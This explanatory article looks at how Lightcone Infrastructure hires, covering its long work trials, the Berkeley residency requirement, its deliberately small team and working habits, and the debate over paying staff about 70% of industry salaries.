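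A similar disagreement followed Habryka's memo *Tell people as early as possible it's not going to work out*, which is mainly about access to communities such as LessWrong. He argues that turning away poor fits early spares them wasted effort and prevents bitter fallings-out later. One commenter said they had seen excessive selectivity lead to "homogeneity, resentment, and cults". Another doubted that anyone could identify the most damaging members in advance, since nearly everyone who writes decent posts turns out fine. Habryka replied that a bad fit is usually obvious. If he is right, a short trial should be enough to judge whether someone fits in, and longer trials are easier to justify as a test of how people work.

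### How the trials work

Lightcone planned to give candidates for venue lead an interview, possibly a work test, a two-week trial and then a three-month trial. In 2026 the default was a trial of one to two weeks, followed by another of one to three months if Lightcone expected things to work out. Habryka called the arrangement "quite negotiable", because many people can't do a three-month trial without quitting their job and so need a firmer offer first.

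Few AI safety employers ask for this much. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that also hires in Berkeley, described a shorter process in *Operations Generalist* (2024), with a screening call, a test task, three interviews and, for some candidates, a short work trial. The trial in FAR.AI's *People Operations Generalist* advertisement lasts one day.

Robert gives a rare first-hand account of getting a job at Lightcone. He contacted Ruby, who led the LessWrong team, on 3 April 2022. Over the next month he had more calls, visited the offices to talk to Habryka and passed some technical screens. In May he flew to Berkeley for the final stage, an on-site trial, and he started work on 5 July. He says the trial "must've gone ok" but doesn't describe what he did in it. His account shows that a candidate could go from first contact to starting work in about three months, but he is only one successful applicant.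 People whom Lightcone turned down after a trial would know more about how a failed trial affects a candidate, but they don't seem to have published their accounts.

The research above doesn't cover trials lasting months. The closest method it covers is the work sample test, and a trial is in effect a very long one. A trial should be more informative than a brief test because one bad day or lucky task matters less. It also lets Lightcone see how someone copes when their task changes, which an interview can hardly show. But a trial a hundred times as long need not be anywhere near a hundred times as accurate. If a candidate spends the whole trial on one project, Lightcone learns little about how they would handle the next. Habryka may also come to like or dislike someone for reasons unrelated to their work, and a supervisor's later rating could repeat the same bias.

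Candidates can also find out whether they enjoy constant argument and interruptions before they commit. In a 2021 comment on *The LessWrong Team is now Lightcone Infrastructure, come work with us!*, Habryka said he had urged people to look seriously at other jobs even after he made them an offer, so that both sides could be confident in the choice. Duleba similarly advises employers to show candidates "what's weird and unfortunate about you" during interviews.

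But if a three-month trial fails, Lightcone has lost some time and money, while the candidate may have lost a job. A trial of a week or two is much easier to defend because it can fit into a holiday. The long trial favours people with savings, no children and an employer who will take them back, so it could make an already uniform team more uniform. Firmer offers help only if candidates feel able to ask for them.

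Visas may also make work trials hard to start for some foreign candidates. Lightcone has sponsored many H-1B visas, which let US employers hire skilled foreign workers, and in 2021 four-fifths of its team were not American, so foreign candidates clearly can get through the process. But someone already in the United States on an H-1B generally can't start working for a new employer, even on trial, until that employer files its own petition.

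### Moving to Berkeley

Anyone who passes also has to live near Berkeley. The commenter who asked Lightcone for jobs in other cities in 2021 wrote that the generalist role was "basically my dream job" until he read that staff had to be in the area full-time. He had just spoken to a friend who wanted to leave finance for AI safety, but moving would have meant giving up a city, a community and a house, and the friend's partner had a job. Another reader found the lack of remote work strange on economic grounds. A Lightcone team member answered that the Bay Area already had enough organisations to fill a shared office, while other cities first needed people to found some. Lightcone offered a generous relocation package, though that doesn't solve the problem of a partner's career.

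The Berkeley requirement makes sense for people who run a building and often work in pairs. It is harder to justify for an engineer who works only on LessWrong, and FAR.AI was willing to let exceptional operations candidates work remotely. Lightcone would probably reply that it doesn't want engineers who work only on LessWrong. By 2026 it was no longer advertising for any, so the generalist model and the Berkeley requirement now help justify each other.

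A reader pointed out that the venue-lead form was still open after hiring had stopped, and asked Lightcone to update *Hiring* so that people would not waste their time. This was another burden on applicants that Lightcone could have avoided quite easily. Habryka's advice to tell people as early as possible that something won't work out also applies here.

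## A small in-house team paid 70% of industry salaries

### Why the core team stayed small

Lightcone hired about one person a year for its core team over its first six years and ended up with seven. Habryka wanted the team to grow slowly. When a prospective donor asked in 2023 what Lightcone would do with double the budget, he said it would hire only slightly faster, because he thinks hiring too fast is a very common way for organisations to fail. The team also shrank at times. His budget for the following year listed nine core staff, but by October 2023 the team had seven.

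He argues in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* that a small team whose members have worked together for years can change direction more easily, because a new idea about strategy soon reaches everyone. One of his long-serving colleagues made the fullest case for this in *Don't grow your org fast*, published in November 2025. Four people who spend a lot of time together can share one picture of the work. Seven or eight can just about hold a meeting in which everyone takes part. Ten or twelve have to split up, and after that they need middle managers. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk, which is 21 pairs for seven people, 66 for twelve and 780 for forty.

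The essay's main example is Lightcone's move from websites to buildings. The team had five or six members when Habryka decided that in-person work mattered more. They agreed, and all switched except the essay's author, who volunteered to keep working on LessWrong. An organisation with 20 or 40 web engineers could hardly have asked them all to design rooms and manage builders. It would have had to replace many of them, and would more likely have kept making websites. But Lightcone also hires people who are willing to switch to different kinds of work, so its size only partly explains the move.

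A small team can also take more care over each new member. The essay argues that a bad hire does more harm than a good one does good, especially if the bad hire later helps choose others. It mentions a site outage that followed a decision made by a trial candidate and approved by a fairly new team member. In a team that grows quickly, newcomers approve each other's work more often.

One reader agreed that many companies grow too fast but added that some should grow and don't. Lightcone may be one of these, given its shortage of designers.

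### How seven people share the work

Habryka manages almost everyone on the core team, and leadership of individual projects rotates, so Lightcone has hardly any middle managers. Pairs who share a top priority spend many hours discussing it. Habryka spends much of his day walking from desk to desk, asking people what is holding them up and helping them fix it.

This means a lot of interruptions. A reader commenting on *How my team at Lightcone sometimes gets stuff done*, a 2022 post by a team member who writes as Bird Concept, described similar habits at fast-growing companies. Everything moved faster, but people spent 40 hours a week being interrupted and did another 20 to 30 hours of concentrated work after the office emptied. Someone from Lightcone replied that its campus team often did concentrated work in pairs, and that the LessWrong team had fewer interruptions.

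Many Lightcone staff still routinely work 60 hours a week. Habryka thinks about one all-nighter every six months is a sign of a well-judged workload. The team averages slightly fewer, which he takes as a reason to be a little more ambitious. One staff member wrote that the long hours seemed connected to the way Lightcone works, though they did not fully understand why. This may be partly because staff have to be available when colleagues can't continue without an answer from them.

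In 2025, Habryka began writing a short memo every Sunday about how he wants people to work. The first one he published, *Question the Requirements*, adapts Elon Musk's rule that staff should challenge every requirement, whoever set it. Habryka advises anyone handing over a task to describe both the problem and a concrete solution, so that the other person can discard the solution and still solve the problem.

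In one of his examples, he asked a colleague, Ronny, to simplify the check-in system for events. Ronny answered that Lightcone shouldn't have one, because individual room bookings had brought in only about $3,000 over the last few events and had taken up rooms that could have held sessions. He suggested cutting bookable rooms by 60%, after which a better booking system would hardly be worth the effort.

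A commenter pointed out that this can waste time. If a change is quick to make and easy to undo, it may be faster to try it than to debate it. Lawyers and hardware engineers may also have good reasons that they can't explain quickly to an outsider.

Habryka also wants staff to automate routine work instead of hiring people to do it. A task that takes half of one person's time uses about 7% of a seven-person team's time, but only 0.5% of a 100-person team's. He tells staff to check first whether a task is necessary, then automate whichever steps they can. He will often accept a worse result if it frees someone's time. On LessWrong, for example, automatic limits on how often some users can post replaced many difficult decisions about whether to warn or ban them.

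Building these systems also takes time. Lightcone had to rebuild much of its accounting system because it found no realistic way to automate QuickBooks. In 2025 it spent about eight months of staff time, roughly a tenth of the core team's year, reorganising LessWrong's code. Pages now load faster and AI coding assistants can work with the code more easily, but the project was controversial among the staff.

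### The costs of staying small

Habryka estimates that Lightcone can keep eight to ten pieces of work going at once, and sometimes drops one even then. He therefore asks staff to finish or cancel things quickly and to avoid vague promises, such as an event many months away with no date. Staff have little time for side projects, and one team member developed training in reasoning mostly outside working hours. When he took two days off to run workshops, he gave Lightcone about $1,500 of the profit towards his salary.

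Anyone with too much to keep track of is supposed to hand some of it to Habryka. This protects the others but adds work for the person who already manages nearly all of them. *Don't grow your org fast* acknowledges that he may become a bottleneck, and to some extent he seems to have become one when FTX's estate sued Lightcone. Habryka says that, partly because of the lawsuit, new ideas about strategy spread less easily through the team in the two years before late 2024, which weakened the main advantage of having a small team.

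Sharing staff between projects also limits donors' choices. In late 2024 a reader who valued LessWrong but doubted that it needed more features asked whether people could fund Lightcone's projects separately, and Habryka said they couldn't. He expected about 65% of the core team's work in 2025 to go into LessWrong, but that could change drastically. About $2 million of that year's planned $3 million in net spending was interest on Lighthaven. Even if he laid off all the specialist software staff and a third of the core team, he would save only about 20%.

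Another reader wanted Lightcone to split into two or three organisations, because they would gladly recommend donations to Lighthaven but weren't sure that LessWrong did more good than harm. A split would let donors fund the campus without the website, but Habryka could no longer move people between the two whenever he wanted.

### What core staff do and what Lightcone buys

The core team managed Lighthaven's renovation, but outsiders did much of the work. In accounts from 2023, Habryka put the previous year's spending on the campus at $6.25 million, which he expected to add about $3.2 million to the property's value. The total included nine months' pay for two core staff and two contractors. At the $230,000 a year that a core employee cost in 2024, the two core staff would account for about $345,000, or less than 6%. Most of the rest presumably went on builders, materials and furniture.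 Three other core staff and one contractor kept working on LessWrong.

Another post by Bird Concept, *How I buy things when Lightcone wants them fast* (2022), shows what core staff added. Its author had obtained ten custom Japanese beds in a week when suppliers first quoted two to three months, and 1,000 square feet of hardwood flooring in three days instead of two weeks. The method begins with asking the seller how much of the wait is for other customers' orders, how much for making the item and how much for shipping. The buyer can then try to shorten each part:

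- **Other orders:** Pay a rush fee, or ask for an item that someone else has cancelled or returned.
- **Production:** Pay for overtime, or ask the workshop to finish one order from start to end instead of making several together. Bird Concept found that about twice a worker's normal pay was usually enough.
- **Shipping:** Use air freight, or collect the item.

Bird Concept got a batch of sofas in two days by renting a truck, since the drive from Los Angeles to San Francisco takes only about 12 hours. The seller of the beds already had a large order for another client in a San Francisco warehouse, so it could send Lightcone some of those and replace them later.

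Lightcone therefore bought the goods and much of the labour, while its own staff looked for ways to get them sooner. This can be worth a well-paid employee's time. Lighthaven's interest is $1 million a year, so each day of delay costs about $2,700 in interest alone. But a commenter noted that most of these methods slow down other customers' orders and that many put more stress on the seller.

Lightcone also sells its own labour, sometimes below cost. The AI Futures Project paid it about $100,000 for its work on *AI 2027*, less than Lightcone spent on salaries for the project. In December 2025, Habryka listed what he would do with more money. He wanted to try out more people and pay contractors so that Lightcone could do more, but he didn't expect to hire many core staff.

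### The 70% rule

Lightcone aims to pay people about 70% of what they could earn in a similar industry job. In 2021 it offered salaries starting at $150,000, which implies industry pay of about $214,000, and said it would pay $315,000 to someone who could earn $450,000. It had paid its founding staff less and began paying more competitive salaries in 2022, as the team grew.

Estimating what someone could earn elsewhere is the difficult part. When a reader asked about this in 2021, Habryka had no fixed method and suggested negotiating or asking a third party. The reader worried that candidates who had to collect other job offers might take one. Habryka thought that would be fine, and already urged people to consider other jobs.

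By late 2024 he was using three kinds of evidence. Some of the generalists had previously earned about 1.4 times their Lightcone salary, as the 70% rule implies. Others had received job offers at that level. For the rest, he had asked independent people with industry experience for an estimate. His estimates are cautious and leave out rare outcomes such as founding a successful company, so some staff probably give up more than 30% of their industry pay.

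The average core salary at the time was about $190,000 and the median about $160,000. One salary of about $300,000, for a chief technology officer who had earned more than $400,000 before joining, pulled the average up. Basing salaries on what other employers would pay fits awkwardly with the way the team works, because two generalists with very different salaries may spend a month on the same project, with the lower-paid one in charge.

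The rule also compares yearly pay, not hourly pay. Someone who works 60 hours a week at Lightcone instead of 40 in industry earns 70% as much for 50% more hours, or about 47% as much per hour. If the industry job took 50 hours a week, they would earn about 58% as much per hour.

Habryka wrote in December 2025 that Lightcone had not raised salaries for quite a while and that its pay had been "drifting downwards" from the 70% rule. If industry pay rose by 3% a year for three years while a Lightcone salary stayed the same, that salary would fall from 70% to 64% of the industry level.

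### Should Lightcone pay more?

The 70% pay policy caused the longest argument in the comments on *The LessWrong Team is now Lightcone Infrastructure, come work with us!*. Effective altruism had a lot of money in 2021, and critics saw no reason for an organisation trying to protect humanity's future to economise on salaries. The commenter AI_WAIFU argued that only a limited number of people will take a pay cut for a cause, and that an organisation shouldn't use them for ordinary software work. Lower pay now can also mean lower pay for the rest of a career. People who shared Lightcone's goals could instead take an industry job, donate part of the salary and stop donating whenever they chose.

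AI_WAIFU also thought the policy, by paying believers less, gave them a reason to hide their commitment. This objection is weaker against Lightcone's actual rule, because the discount is the same for everyone and Lightcone is more likely to hire people who share its goals. Candidates therefore have more reason to exaggerate their commitment than to hide it, and they also have a reason to exaggerate what they could earn elsewhere.

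One defender compared the discount to a landscaper charging her neighbour less than her usual rate to plant a hedge they both want between their gardens. This seems fair because she gets the hedge too. Another commenter answered that if the hedge benefits many other people, they should all contribute and pay her the full rate. Lightcone's situation is closer to this second case, since its work is supposed to benefit everyone.

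Others said lower pay keeps out people who care mainly about money and might put their own advancement before the mission. Critics replied that Lightcone could fire such people instead. They also thought it would lose candidates who believed in the mission but objected to an employer that deliberately underpaid them. A commenter who sometimes did contract work for Lightcone added that buying a house and raising children are normal things to want, so a salary isn't generous merely because a single person can live on it.

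The strongest defence was that Lightcone still paid far more than most nonprofits. For someone at a charity that pays 40% below industry, a job that pays 30% below is a raise. Lightcone could hire such people first and increase its offer if it ran out of them. The size of the pool matters less to a team that hires about one person a year than to a large employer. But Lightcone wants unusually capable people who will move to Berkeley, so even a modest pay cut could rule out some of the few who qualify.

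### Should Lightcone pay less?

By late 2024 Lightcone was short of money, and a potential donor asked whether it had considered halving salaries. Lightcone had budgeted $1.4 million for six core staff, or about $230,000 each. The donor thought this pay would be reasonable if Lightcone were in better shape, but said that in the team's position they would ask for a cut of at least half.

Habryka replied that salaries had already been about half their usual level, on average, for the previous six to eight months. He had given up all his own pay and had donated about $300,000 to Lightcone at the end of 2023. The $230,000 was the total cost of an employee, including payroll taxes, insurance, office space, food and laptops. Average salaries at the normal rate were about 20% lower.

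Half of 70% is 35%, so staff could have earned nearly three times as much elsewhere. Habryka expected to lose people if this continued, and he doesn't think anyone should have to take a pay cut of more than 30% to do this work. He accepts a larger cut himself, mostly to show staff and donors that he is serious about the cause. He estimated that he had averaged about $70,000 a year at Lightcone, among the lowest salaries there. The donor thanked the team for its sacrifices and said they would probably give "some good money".

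The pay gap with AI companies has since become much harder to close. In January 2026 Habryka capped core salaries at around $300,000 to $400,000, because Lightcone couldn't pay 70% of the $5 million or more that some people in AI were earning. A commenter on his December 2025 appeal said senior technical staff at OpenAI earned about $900,000 a year, including shares.

| Industry pay | 70% of it | Lightcone pay under the cap | Share of industry pay |
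|---|---|---|---|
| $214,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 | 70% |
| $450,000 | $315,000 | $300,000 to $315,000 | 67% to 70% |
| $900,000 | $630,000 | $300,000 to $400,000 | 33% to 44% |
| $5 million | $3.5 million | $300,000 to $400,000 | 6% to 8% |

The cap matters less for the other two jobs Lightcone advertised that month. It offered $160,000 to $300,000 for the senior designer, which at 70% implies $229,000 to $429,000 in industry, and $100,000 to $300,000 for the campus co-lead. A designer or an events manager might therefore still give up about 30%, while an engineer who could work at OpenAI would give up more than half. Such an engineer could, however, help build the AI tools for LessWrong that Lightcone planned for 2026.
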